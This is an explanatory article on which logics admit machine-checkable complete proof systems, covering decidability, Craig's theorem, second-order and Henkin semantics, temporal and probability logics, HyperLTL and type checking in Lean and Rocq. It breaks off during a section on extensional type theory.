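# Which Logics a Machine Can Check, and Which Safety Proofs Automated Checkers Can Verify

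## What does it mean for a machine to check a proof?

A proof checker is a program that takes a formal statement and a candidate proof of it, always halts, and accepts the proof exactly when it follows the rules of a fixed formal system. Mathematicians use proof checkers on proofs too long or intricate for referees to read with confidence. Engineers use them to show that a chip design or a piece of software meets a written requirement. Harrison, an Intel engineer, built a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks the result. His 2008 survey, *Formal Proof*, argues for using checkers in both mathematics and engineering, partly because peer review can miss errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for a decade before anyone found the flaw.

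People wanted proofs of this kind before there were computers. Also in 1879, Gottlob Frege published what may be the first comprehensive formal system for logic and mathematics. It turned out to contain a contradiction, now known as Russell's paradox. The system allowed the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and that set is a member of itself if and only if it is not. David Hilbert wanted proofs written so exactly that mathematicians could prove theorems about them, above all that no proof ends in a contradiction. He also asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists", applied to individual objects. Kurt Gödel in 1931, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936, answered with theorems about what formal systems and machines cannot do. These theorems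 rely on an exact definition of proof, which a checker also needs.

### A proof of "p implies p", line by line

A formal system has a language, which fixes which strings of symbols count as formulas; axioms, which are the formulas one may write down without argument; and rules, which allow new formulas to follow from earlier ones. A small example will do. Its formulas are the letters p, q, r and so on, together with every expression A → B ("if A then B") in which A and B are themselves formulas. Its axioms are all the formulas that fit one of two patterns:

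- A1: A → (B → A)
- A2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

The proof system's only rule is modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and A → B. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by this rule. The last formula is the one being proved.

Proving even p → p takes five lines here. Metamath's *Theorem idALT* (1992), an entry in a large online library of machine-checked proofs, gives the standard proof, which appears step for step in several logic textbooks.

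| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p → (p → p) | A1 |
| 2 | p → ((p → p) → p) | A1 |
| 3 | (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)) | A2 |
| 4 | (p → (p → p)) → (p → p) | modus ponens, lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | p → p | modus ponens, lines 1 and 4 |

Line 1 fits A1 with p for both A and B. Line 2 fits A1 with p for A and p → p for B. Line 3 fits A2 with p for A, p → p for B and p for C. For line 4, the checker confirms, symbol for symbol, that line 3 consists of line 2 followed by an arrow and line 4. For line 5, it confirms in the same way that line 4 consists of line 1 followed by an arrow and line 5. None of these checks depends on what the arrow means.

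If line 1 is changed to p → (q → p) and the other lines stay the same, the checker rejects the list. The new line 1 is still an axiom, since it fits A1 with q for B, and lines 2 to 4 pass as before. Line 5 fails because modus ponens requires line 4 to begin with a copy of line 1, and line 4 begins with p → (p → p). The rejection applies only to this list, and the formula p → p is still provable. Putting q into the matching places of lines 2, 3 and 4 repairs the proof, and Metamath's *adh-minim-idALT* (2023) has exactly that variant.

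### What checking requires

Suppose a candidate proof has n lines, with no reasons given for any of them. The checker compares each line with the two axiom patterns and, if neither fits, with every pair of earlier lines. There are fewer than n² such pairs, so the search ends. If the candidate is not a list of formulas, the checker rejects it at the first line that breaks the grammar. The program therefore gives an answer on every input.

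For a machine to check proofs, the grammar, the axioms and the rules must all be decidable. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program halts with the correct answer on every input. For example, whether a whole number is prime is decidable by trial division. *Computability theory* (Mundici and Sieg, 1998) describes the notion of "program" used here, Turing computability, as the precise counterpart of the informal idea of effective calculation, and notes that it is idealised because it puts no limit on time or memory.

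A machine can check proofs that draw on infinitely many axioms, provided a program can recognise each axiom. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole-number arithmetic, includes one instance of mathematical induction for every property P that the language can express: if P holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then P holds of every number. A program can recognise these instances by their shape. Tennant (1997), in *decidability of sets of axioms*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, explains that to tell whether a proof establishes a theorem, one has to be able to tell whether each premise is a permitted axiom. He also notes that some instances of induction are logical truths that contain no information about numbers, and by Church's theorem no program can sort those from the rest. This does not prevent proof checking, because the checker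 only has to determine whether a formula is an axiom.

If every true statement of arithmetic were an axiom, each would have a one-line proof. No program could check these proofs, because no program can decide which statements of arithmetic are true.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A machine given a statement without a proof has to search for one. It can generate every finite string of symbols in order of length, run the checker on each, and stop when one passes. If a proof exists, this search eventually finds it. If none exists, the search runs forever, and someone waiting for it to finish can't tell whether a proof is still to come.

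Logicians describe this asymmetry by calling the set of provable statements recursively enumerable, meaning that a program can list its members one by one but is not guaranteed to recognise non-members. Davis (2000), in *first order and second order logic*, on the same mailing list as Tennant, treats this property as a test of whether something counts as a reasoning system. He argues that a convincing proof must come with an algorithm a doubter can use to verify it, so the pairs of premises and conclusions that the system connects must be recursively enumerable. The valid formulas of second-order logic, which also quantifies over properties, fail this test because they are not recursively enumerable.

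The same lopsidedness appears in single statements. An existence claim, or Σ1 claim, says that some object passes a decidable test. "The number 2³² + 1 has a divisor other than 1 and itself" is one, and the divisor 641 proves it. "This formula has a proof" is another, with the checker as the test. A universal claim, or Π1 claim, says that every object passes a decidable test. Pierre de Fermat conjectured that all numbers of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 are prime. They are prime for n = 0 to 4, but n = 5 gives 2³² + 1, so the same 641 that proves the existence claim refutes the universal one. Had the conjecture been true, checking any finite number of cases would not have proved it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is still open, and checking more even numbers cannot prove it.

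Harrison warns more strongly against relying on evidence from cases. Calculation shows that the number of primes up to n does not exceed a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral of n, for any n up to 10²⁰, yet mathematicians have proved that the inequality reverses infinitely often. He compares this with software testing, which examines a few cases of the universal claim that a program works on all inputs.

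The claim that a program halts is also an existence claim, because it means that there is some number of steps after which the program has stopped. If the claim is true, running the program will confirm it. But no program can decide for every program whether it halts. Strachey (1965) published a version of the following short proof. Suppose a program T could take any program R and always correctly answer whether R halts. Then we could write a program P that runs T on P itself, loops forever if T answers "halts", and stops if T answers "does not halt". Either answer would be wrong, so T cannot exist.

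The set of halting programs is therefore recursively enumerable but not decidable. For each program, one can write a first-order formula that is valid exactly when the program halts, so a procedure that decided validity would also decide halting. Turing (1936) concluded in *On Computable Numbers* that Hilbert's decision problem has no solution, and Church reached the same conclusion independently. Some weaker logics are decidable. For example, one can decide whether a formula built only from letters and connectives such as → and "not" is valid by trying every assignment of true and false to the letters.

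A program can check the proof that no program can decide halting. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, led their theorem prover through the proof with nine definitions and ten lemmas, and the check took 75 minutes of processor time. They believed this was the first time a machine had checked a proof that machines cannot solve some problem. They also found a possible naming conflict that Strachey's version does not address. With the most natural definitions, the statement was not a theorem, because the supposed halting tester might contain a subroutine with the same name as the contrary program, and adding the contrary program would then alter the tester. Boyer and Moore therefore had to construct names that could not clash.

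### Proof and truth

A checker's acceptance shows that a list of formulas follows the rules of a formal system. Whether those rules lead only to truths depends on the system itself. A proof system is sound if it proves only valid formulas. The small system above is sound because A1 and A2 are true however one assigns true and false to the letters, and modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. Adding the pattern A → B as a third axiom makes the system unsound, since p → q then has a one-line proof but is false when p is true and q is false. A checker for the enlarged system correctly accepts that proof. The checker is sound in the separate sense that it accepts only real proofs of its system, but those proofs no longer show that a formula is valid.

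A system is complete if it proves every formula that is valid in its logic. The small system is incomplete because ((p → q) → p) → p is true under every assignment but can't be derived from A1, A2 and modus ponens. Adding this formula's pattern as a third axiom makes the system complete for formulas made only of letters and arrows.

No such addition closes the gap in arithmetic between what is true and what a system with a checker can prove. "Valid" in first-order logic means true under every interpretation of the symbols. Harrison observes that even 1 + 1 = 2 is not valid in this sense, because an interpretation can assign the number 7 to both "1" and "2" and multiplication to "+". Truth in arithmetic means truth about the actual whole numbers, and it follows from work by Gödel and Tarski that the true statements are not even recursively enumerable. Since the provable statements of any system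 with a checker are recursively enumerable, the two sets differ. A system that proves only truths must therefore leave some truths unproved.

People easily mistake such a truth for a correct proof that the checker failed to recognise. A commenter called timtyler did so on the discussion forum LessWrong, under *AI cooperation in practice*, a 2010 post by the user cousin_it. The post posed a puzzle about a program that searches all possible proofs up to an enormous length for one showing that the program itself returns 1. Timtyler objected that "An automated proof-checker can identify some correct proofs—but not all of them." He cited Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and offered a sentence to the effect of "this proof checker can never prove this statement to be true". The checker will never approve a proof of that sentence, so the sentence is true, and people can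 prove that it is.

But as another commenter replied, the human argument assumes that the checker's formal system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The argument is therefore not a proof in that system, and the checker is correct to reject it. Adding the consistency assumption as an axiom gives a stronger system, and a checker for that system will accept the argument once someone writes it out in full. Later in the thread, timtyler explained that he had been thinking of truths that are unprovable from some chosen axioms but provable from stronger ones. Many such truths exist, but they are not evidence that the checker for the original system rejects a correct proof.

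He was more justified in doubting that every set of axioms allows mechanical checking. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter had described one that does not. The construction starts with Peano arithmetic and goes through all the statements of its language in order, adding as a new axiom each statement that the axioms so far neither prove nor refute. The resulting theory proves or refutes every statement of arithmetic, and it is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. A program cannot check proofs in this theory because no program can list its axioms.

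A proved theorem about a machine may still not hold for the machine that someone built. Harrison distinguishes the actual requirements, the mathematical specification meant to capture them, the mathematical model of the system, and the system itself. A proof connects the model with the specification, but it does not establish that the specification states what people wanted or that the hardware behaves like the model. Testing can also rely on a faulty reference. Intel discovered the division error in its early Pentium processors, which cost the company around $500 million, when it used the faulty chip as the standard for testing the next generation.

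## Which logics have a complete proof system that a machine can check?

A logic has a sound and complete proof system that a machine can check exactly when its valid formulas are recursively enumerable, meaning that a program can list them. Davis used one direction of this equivalence to test reasoning systems. Because both directions hold, one can determine whether a logic has such a proof system by studying its valid formulas, without first proposing axioms.

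### From proofs to lists and back

Suppose a logic has a sound and complete proof system with a checker. A program can run the checker on every finite string in turn and print the last line of each proof that passes. It prints only valid formulas because the system is sound, and it eventually prints every valid formula because the system is complete.

For the converse, suppose a program prints the valid formulas as F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Then the number n can count as a proof of Fₙ. To check it, a machine runs the program until it has printed Fₙ and compares Fₙ with the formula to be proved. This always halts, so it meets the definition of a proof checker, though it does not resemble a system of axioms and rules.

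In 1953 William Craig found a way to turn a machine-generated list of a logic's valid formulas, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, into a proof system that a machine can check. His axioms repeat each formula according to its place on the list. They are F₀, then F₁ ∧ F₁, then F₂ ∧ F₂ ∧ F₂ and so on, where ∧ means "and" and Fₙ appears n + 1 times. If the axioms were simply the formulas on the list, a checker might wait forever for a formula that never appears. With the repetition, the checker can count the copies to find which place on the list to check. Given (p → p) ∧ (p → p) ∧ (p → p), it counts three copies, computes F₂, and accepts the formula as an axiom if F₂ is p → p. Some formulas split into equal copies in more than one way, since every formula is also one copy of itself, but there are only finitely many ways to try. The system needs one rule, which infers A from a conjunction of copies of A.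 Every valid formula then has a proof of at most two lines, although the first line may be very long.

The device also works for a theory, which is a set of sentences closed under logical deduction. The book chapter *Craig's theorem* states that every theory with a recursively enumerable set of axioms also has a decidable set of axioms. Shoenfield's *Degrees of formal systems* states the result as an equivalence, that a theory is axiomatizable if and only if it is recursively enumerable.

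### Do the axioms have to be decidable?

Tennant's demand that a program be able to recognise the axioms started an argument on his mailing list. In reply, the logician Torkel Franzen suggested that enumerable axioms are enough, provided that a proof includes the computation that generates each axiom it uses. Tennant (1997), in *Do proofs have to be from a decidable axiom set?*, objected that this changes what people present as a proof. If someone offers an ordinary deduction whose premises are B₁, …, Bₘ, a reader who runs the enumeration and has not yet seen B₁ can't tell whether it will ever appear.

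Tennant is right about ordinary deductions, and Franzen is right about deductions that include the computations. Craig's padding shows how little the two differ. A checker can count the copies in a padded axiom to find out how far to run the enumeration, which is the information Franzen wanted the proof to include.

Franzen (1997) also thought that Tennant's condition was too weak for Tennant's own purpose. It requires only that the axioms be decidable, but the checker needs an actual algorithm that decides them. Tennant (1997), in *Decidable axioms sets and algorithms in proofs*, asked how anyone could know that a set was decidable without having the algorithm. Franzen (1997), replying under the same title, suggested taking as axioms all true sentences of arithmetic shorter than some number k of symbols. This set is finite and therefore decidable, since some program has the correct list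 built in. If k is large enough, the set contains either Goldbach's conjecture or its negation, so one of them has a one-line proof. But nobody knows which program has the correct list.

Tennant (1997), in *Pathologically recursive axiomatizations*, accepted the example and worked it through for Goldbach's conjecture. He wanted to add a condition that the community can certify the axioms for itself. Franzen (1997), in *Recursive and independent axiomatizations*, replied that this condition has no mathematical definition, and recommended enumerability as the general requirement, with axiom patterns such as induction where one wants more. He had already called the axioms that come from Craig's device "distinctly unnatural". By the end, the two agreed that decidability alone does not give a mathematician usable axioms. The criterion determines whether a complete checkable system exists, but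 people still have to find one they can use.

### Propositional and first-order logic

Every decidable logic meets the criterion, because a program can go through all formulas and list those that the decision procedure accepts. Propositional logic, the logic of letters and connectives, is decidable. nLab's *decidability*, an entry in an online mathematical wiki, gives monadic predicate logic as another example. Its predicates apply to one object at a time ("x is red" but not "x is taller than y").

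A logic is decidable only if both its valid formulas and its non-valid formulas can be enumerated. A program can then generate both lists in parallel until a given formula appears on one. In first-order logic, only the valid formulas can be enumerated. Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic has a complete proof system, and Church and Turing later proved that it is undecidable.

A systematic attempt to make a formula false illustrates both facts. For example, to make "if some x bears the relation R to every y, then every y has some x that bears R to it" false, we need an object a that bears R to everything and an object b to which nothing bears R. Then a both does and doesn't bear R to b, so the attempt fails after a few steps, and the record of the failed attempt is a proof of the formula.

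Now reverse the formula: "if every y has some x that bears R to it, then some x bears R to every y". To make this false, every object needs something that bears R to it and something to which it does not bear R. Each object we introduce may require further objects, so a mechanical search can go on introducing them forever. It never reaches a contradiction, and its infinite record describes an interpretation in which the formula is false. A finite interpretation also works, such as two people who each admire only themselves, with R meaning "admires". A systematic search always leads either to a contradiction or to an interpretation that makes the formula false, which is why the proof system is complete. But while a search is still running, there is no general way to tell which of the two it will lead to.

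Whether a logic has a complete proof system depends on its language and on which interpretations we allow. Suppose we allow only finite interpretations, as is natural for databases. A program can list the formulas that are not valid by trying all interpretations with one object, then two, and so on, but no program can list the valid ones. For any program, we can write a first-order formula that is true in some finite interpretation exactly when the program halts. The objects in that interpretation are the steps and memory cells of the finished run. The negation of this formula is true in all finite interpretations exactly when the program runs forever. If we could list the formulas true in all finite interpretations, we could decide whether a program halts by running it while watching the list for the negation. Leivant's survey *Higher Order Logic* credits the theorem to Boris Trakhtenbrot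 (1950).

### Why full second-order logic fails

Because first-order logic is complete, it can't describe the whole numbers exactly. Take any set of first-order sentences that are true of the whole numbers, and add a new name c with the sentences "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on. A proof of a contradiction from this larger set would use only finitely many of its sentences, and those are all true if c names a large enough number. So no such proof exists, and by completeness some interpretation makes all the sentences true at once. In that interpretation, c names an object that can't be reached from 0 by adding 1 repeatedly.

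Second-order logic can exclude such objects because its quantifiers also range over properties. Leivant traces the following description of the whole numbers to Richard Dedekind. In it, s(x) is the successor of x, the next whole number.

- 0 is not the successor of anything.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- For every property R, if R holds of 0, and holds of s(x) whenever it holds of x, then R holds of everything.
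- x + 0 = x, and x + s(y) = s(x + y).
- x × 0 = 0, and x × s(y) = (x × y) + x.

Let D be the conjunction of these sentences. Logicians call D categorical because all interpretations that make it true have the same structure. Take any such interpretation, and let R be the property of being reachable from 0 in finitely many successor steps. R holds of 0, and it holds of s(x) whenever it holds of x, so by the induction sentence every object is reachable from 0. Different numbers of steps also lead to different objects. If m steps and some larger number n of steps led to the same object, we could cancel successors until 0 was the successor of something, which D rules out. The objects are therefore a copy of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the equations determine every sum and product.

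A sentence ψ of arithmetic is true exactly when the second-order sentence D → ψ is valid. If ψ is true of the whole numbers, it is true in every interpretation that makes D true, so D → ψ is valid. If ψ is false of the whole numbers, D → ψ is also false of them, so it is not valid.

Suppose second-order logic had a sound and complete proof system with a checker. By the argument above, a program could list the valid formulas. It could then pick out those of the form D → ψ and print each ψ, which would list all the truths of arithmetic. For every ψ, either ψ or its negation would appear in the list, so the program could decide any arithmetical question. One such question is whether a given program halts, since arithmetic can encode the steps of a computation as numbers. No program can decide that, so second-order logic has no sound and complete proof system with a checker.

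The set of valid second-order formulas is far more complicated than the set of arithmetical truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) gives a sentence that is true in some interpretation exactly when the continuum hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is about the sizes of infinite sets, and the usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute it if they are consistent. Davis had noted that Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are each equivalent to the validity of a second-order sentence. He took this to show how intractable second-order validity is, and did not think it shed light on either conjecture.

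Some logics stronger than first-order logic have a complete checker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that first-order logic with the added quantifier "there are uncountably many" has a completeness theorem. Adding the seemingly more modest "there are infinitely many" instead destroys completeness. With that quantifier, one can require every number to have only finitely many numbers below it, which excludes the object c and gives another categorical description of the whole numbers. Leivant shows that quantifying over only finite sets has the same effect. The argument about D applies to any logic that can describe the whole numbers, with addition and multiplication, in one sentence.

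### What Henkin semantics gives up

Leon Henkin recovered a completeness theorem for second-order logic in 1950 by changing which interpretations count. Under full semantics, second-order quantifiers range over all sets of objects in the domain and all relations among them. Henkin let each interpretation specify the collection of sets and relations that these quantifiers range over. The collection must satisfy the axioms of the proof system, most importantly comprehension, which requires every formula of the language to define a set or relation in the collection. A sentence is provable from the axioms exactly when it is true in all such interpretations, which are called Henkin models.

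Leivant proves this by translating second-order logic into first-order logic. The translation treats sets as another sort of object, represents "x is an element of X" with an ordinary two-place predicate, and adds first-order axioms for how sets behave. Every translated sentence that follows from these axioms then has a proof, by Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic.

Henkin's theorem uses the same axioms and rules, so the same sentences are provable. Fewer sentences count as valid, because a valid sentence now has to be true in more interpretations.

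Henkin semantics can't describe structures as exactly as full semantics can. D is true in some Henkin models that contain an object besides 0, 1, 2, and so on. Induction doesn't rule this object out, because the set {0, 1, 2, …} is missing from the model's collection. The axioms for the real numbers have only uncountable models under full semantics, but they also have countable Henkin models. We can't fix this by adding a sentence that the collection contains every set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the obvious candidate, "for every X there is a Y with the same elements", but this is true in every Henkin model because X and Y range over the same collection.

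One of the encyclopedia's examples, the Fraenkel model, shows that comprehension cannot prove the sentence "the domain has a linear order", which is valid under full semantics if we assume the axiom of choice in the background. The model's domain is an infinite set A. Its collection contains a relation exactly when there is some finite set E of elements of A such that every rearrangement of A that keeps the elements of E in place leaves the relation unchanged. This collection satisfies comprehension, but no relation in it is a linear order of A. Swapping two objects x and y outside a relation's set E leaves the relation unchanged, so x comes before y exactly when y comes before x, which is impossible in a linear order.

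Adding the well-ordering principle as an axiom closes this gap. Under this principle, some relation orders the domain in a line so that every non-empty set of objects has a first member. The argument about D shows that other gaps remain after any additions that a program can list.

### Proofs with infinitely many premises

Another way to get completeness is to allow infinite proofs. The omega-rule infers "P(n) for every n" from the infinitely many premises P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. Adding it to Peano arithmetic makes every truth of arithmetic provable. Calculation proves the true equations between particular numbers. A true existence claim follows from one of its instances, and a true statement about all numbers follows from its instances by the omega-rule. The instances are simpler than the statement, so we can assume by induction that they already have proofs. For example, if Goldbach's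 conjecture is true, it has a proof with one premise for each even number above 2, and each premise takes only a finite calculation.

A checker can't read such a proof to the end. The same problem arises in the infinitary language L_ω₁ω, whose formulas can join countably many others with "and" or "or". In this language, we can replace the induction sentence in D with the formula "every x is 0, or s(0), or s(s(0)), and so on without end". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists L_ω₁ω among the languages with a completeness theorem, but its proofs, and even its formulas, can be infinite.

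We could try to compress an infinite proof into a program that takes n and prints a proof of P(n). A checker would then have to confirm that the program succeeds for every n, and no program can decide all claims of this kind. If the program came with an ordinary finite proof that it always succeeds, a machine could check the two together. But the conclusions provable this way would be recursively enumerable, so a sound system of this kind cannot prove every truth of arithmetic.

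### Time

Temporal logic describes how things change. Its propositional form is linear temporal logic, where an interpretation is an endless sequence of moments 0, 1, 2 and so on, with each letter true or false at each moment. It adds operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually" to the usual connectives. An engineer can require, for instance, that always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a reply.

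This logic is decidable even though its moments of time are ordered like the whole numbers. We can translate each letter p into the set P of moments at which p is true, and "always p" into "every moment from now on is in P". This gives a statement about the whole numbers that quantifies over numbers and sets of numbers and uses successor but neither addition nor multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Büchi and Elgot proved statements of this kind decidable in the early 1960s, using automata that read infinite inputs. The argument against second-order logic does not apply here because the equations for + and × in D have no counterpart in these statements.

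It does apply once we add quantifiers over objects. Let c be a name whose value may change over time, while 0, s, + and × keep their meanings. Now replace the induction sentence in D with three conditions: c starts as 0; at every moment, the next value of c is the successor of its current value; and every object is the value of c at some moment. Every object can then be reached from 0 in finitely many steps, so a single sentence again describes the whole numbers. First-order temporal logic over this kind of time therefore has no complete checkable system.

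### Probability

In *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, Joseph Halpern studies two ways of adding probability to first-order logic. One puts probabilities on the objects in the domain, for claims such as "a randomly chosen bird flies with probability greater than 0.9". The other puts them on possible worlds, for degrees of belief, such as how likely it is that a particular bird, Tweety, flies. Halpern reports that no complete axiomatisation is possible in general, but he gives sound and complete systems for restricted cases.

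For probabilities on the domain, consider the sentence "every object has the same probability of being chosen, and that probability is greater than zero". If the probability is 1/100, there can't be more than 100 objects, so the sentence is true only in finite domains. Every finite domain also has probabilities that make it true. The claim that this sentence implies an ordinary first-order formula is therefore valid exactly when the formula is true in all finite interpretations. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can list the formulas that are true in all finite interpretations, so no program can list the valid sentences of this logic.

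The argument compares probabilities but never adds or multiplies them. Martín Abadi and Halpern had used polynomials in the probabilities to prove much stronger results about how far from decidable these logics are. *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) obtains the same lower bounds for small fragments of both logics that have no addition or multiplication, so forbidding arithmetic on probabilities would not make the logics tractable. Restricting the predicates helps more, since validity is decidable when the probabilities are on the domain, all predicates are one-place, and there is no equality sign.

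### Several runs at once

Some requirements concern more than one run of a system. A program hides its secret inputs from an observer if any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ. Linear temporal logic describes one run at a time and can't express this. HyperLTL extends it with the quantifiers "for every run" and "there is a run", and its interpretations are sets of runs.

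The valid formulas of HyperLTL are not recursively enumerable. To see why, take any program M and use a run to store a snapshot of M's memory, with one memory cell at each moment. Mark exactly one moment in each run as a clock. A HyperLTL formula can then require the following:

- Some run stores M's starting snapshot.
- If a run has its clock mark at moment 0, its snapshot shows that M has halted.
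- For every other run, there is a run that stores M's next snapshot and has its clock mark one moment earlier.

The clock mark moves down by one at each step of the computation, starting from M's first snapshot, and must reach 0, by which point M must have halted. The formula is therefore true in some set of runs only if M halts. If M halts after k steps, the k + 1 snapshots make the formula true, with the first clock mark at moment k. The negation of the formula is therefore valid exactly when M runs forever, so a program that listed the valid formulas of HyperLTL would let us decide halting.

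Validity here means truth in every set of runs. An engineer usually wants to know whether one particular system meets a HyperLTL requirement, which is decidable if the system has finitely many states.

The table collects the answers. In the row for the omega-rule, "valid" means true of the whole numbers.

| Logic | Is validity decidable? | Are the valid sentences enumerable? | Is there a complete checkable system? | Used for |
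|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Yes | Yes | Yes | Circuits, scheduling |
| First-order | No | Yes | Yes | Axiomatic mathematics, program proofs |
| First-order, finite interpretations only | No | No | No | Database queries |
| Second-order, full semantics | No | No | No | Exact descriptions of number systems |
| Second-order, Henkin semantics | No | Yes | Yes | Formal proofs in higher-order systems |
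| Arithmetic with the omega-rule | No | No | No (complete, but proofs are infinite) | Studying the strength of arithmetical theories |
| Infinitary L_ω₁ω | Does not apply (formulas can be infinite) | Does not apply | No (complete, but proofs can be infinite) | Study of mathematical structures |
| Linear temporal, propositional | Yes | Yes | Yes | Requirements on hardware and protocols |
| First-order temporal, moments 0, 1, 2, … | No | No | No | Systems whose data change over time |
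| First-order probability | No | No | No | Statistical claims, degrees of belief |
| HyperLTL | No | No | No | Secrecy and other comparisons of runs |

### Working without a complete system

Machines can still check proofs in a logic with a "no" in the fourth column. Any decidable set of valid axioms, with decidable rules that never lead from valid formulas to an invalid one, gives a sound system with a checker. The checker halts on every candidate proof, and its results are as reliable as in propositional logic. But there is no guarantee that every valid formula has a proof in the system.

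People who prove things in second-order logic already work this way. Davis describes the textbook version as first-order reasoning with a strong comprehension principle, and its provable sentences are recursively enumerable. Leivant considers such systems suitable for formalising much of mathematics and computer science. Some of the programs he mentions, such as Peter Andrews's TPS and Lawrence Paulson's Isabelle, use a notation due to Church in which formulas are functions whose values are true and false. "For all x" is then a function that takes a property and returns true if the property holds of everything. Users can also quantify over numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets and so on, so they can state induction as one axiom instead of an infinite family. Some provers use richer type theories, and their designers also have to make sure that checking a proof always halts.

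Moving to first-order logic would not recover the missing theorems of arithmetic. With its proof system, we can derive everything that follows from our chosen axioms, but no set of true axioms that a program can list implies every arithmetical truth. In first-order set theory, the same incompleteness therefore lies in the axioms instead of the logic. People sometimes call a sentence "undecidable" when the axioms neither prove nor refute it, but nLab recommends "independent" because "undecidable" also describes a set of formulas whose membership no program can decide.

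An incomplete system can still prove a good deal about structures that its axioms fail to pin down, such as the whole numbers. Henkin models include unintended versions of the whole numbers, but Väänänen and Wang showed in 2015 that the proof system of second-order logic can prove that the standard description of the whole numbers is categorical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this means that any two structures that fit the description within a single Henkin model are copies of each other. The unintended versions appear only when one compares different Henkin models from outside.

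## Can proof checking in type theory be undecidable?

Proof checking in type theory can be undecidable if a proof leaves out steps that the checker has to reconstruct. The finite proofs discussed so far included every step. Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), two widely used proof assistants, store a proof as a term, an expression much like a small program, in a formal language called a type theory. A term leaves out some of the reasoning, and whether a program can always check it depends on what is missing.

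### Checking a term by hand

In type theory every term has a type, much as values in a programming language have types such as number or string. "Propositions as types" treats a statement as a type and its proofs as the terms of that type. A proof of p → q is then a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Proof checking is therefore type checking, which means checking that a term has the type claimed for it.

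*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) gives the three rules for the arrow. These slides cover the theory behind Lean and a second checker for it, written in Lean.

- A variable has the type that the term declares for it.
- If e has type A → B and a has type A, then e a (the function e applied to a) has type B.
- If e has type B whenever x has type A, then λx : A. e (the function that takes x and returns e) has type A → B.

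The rule for applying a function is modus ponens. The five-line proof of p → p becomes the term λx : p. x.

For a slightly larger example, suppose someone claims that the term λf : p → q. λg : q → r. λx : p. g (f x) proves (p → q) → ((q → r) → (p → r)).

| Part of the term | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| f, g, x | p → q, q → r, p | declared |
| f x | q | f applied to x |
| g (f x) | r | g applied to f x |
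| λx : p. g (f x) | p → r | function of x |
| λg : q → r. λx : p. g (f x) | (q → r) → (p → r) | function of g |
| the whole term | (p → q) → ((q → r) → (p → r)) | function of f |

The last type matches the claim, so the checker accepts the term. It would reject f (g x), because g takes a proof of q and x is a proof of p. The shape of the term determines which rule applies at each point, so the checker never has to search.

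### Why the checker has to compute

To prove statements about numbers, we need types that mention terms. A proof of "for every n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n), so the type of its result depends on its input. Equations are types too. For any a, the term refl a ("reflexivity") proves a = a.

Suppose someone offers refl 4 as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. Its type is 4 = 4, which is a different string of symbols. With the equations for addition from the previous section, 2 + 2 becomes s(2 + 1), then s(s(2 + 0)), then s(s(2)), which is 4. The two types are therefore definitionally equal, meaning that the theory's computation rules identify them. A rule called conversion lets a term of one type count as a term of any definitionally equal type. The term refl 4 does not record the use of this rule, so the checker has to determine that conversion is needed and do the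 computation itself.

Computation does not establish every true equation. Van den Berg and den Besten (2021) point out that with the usual definition of addition, x + 0 equals x by definition but 0 + x does not. Proving that 0 + x equals x requires induction, because no computation rule applies to 0 + x while x is unknown. One can also define addition so that 0 + x equals x by definition and the equation for x + 0 requires induction instead.

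They also distinguish two things a machine might check. One is a derivation, which lists every rule used, including each conversion. Checking a derivation is as easy as checking the lists of formulas in earlier sections. The other is a bare term, for which the checker has to determine whether any derivation exists.

### Theories in which every computation ends

In Per Martin-Löf's intensional type theory, a program can check bare terms because every well-typed term normalises, which means that computing it always ends in a form that cannot be simplified further. To compare two terms, the program can compute both forms and compare them.

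Lennon-Bertrand (2025), in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?*, separates three properties of a checker: terms it reports as equal are equal, terms it reports as unequal are unequal, and it always answers. The third property requires normalisation, which also implies that the theory is consistent, since a proof of a falsehood would compute to a simplest form and no such form exists. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own normalisation. Rocq's checker uses the same method for a larger theory, so the guarantee that it always halts depends on assuming normalisation, which Rocq cannot prove for its own theory.

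Even a checker that is certain to halt may take far too long. Van den Berg and den Besten adapt an example from Herman Geuvers and Freek Wiedijk that uses the Ackermann function A, which grows extremely fast. The term refl(A(3, 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3)) is a correct proof that A(3, 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3) = A(4, 3). A typical checker would try to compute both numbers and would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. People can prove the equation in a few lines from the formula A(3, n) = 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3, but the term does not contain that argument.

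### Missing proofs and missing types

Extensional type theory broadens definitional equality to include any a and b for which there is a proof of a = b. This is convenient for users, who can replace a with b without citing the proof. But the checker may need a proof that is missing from the term.

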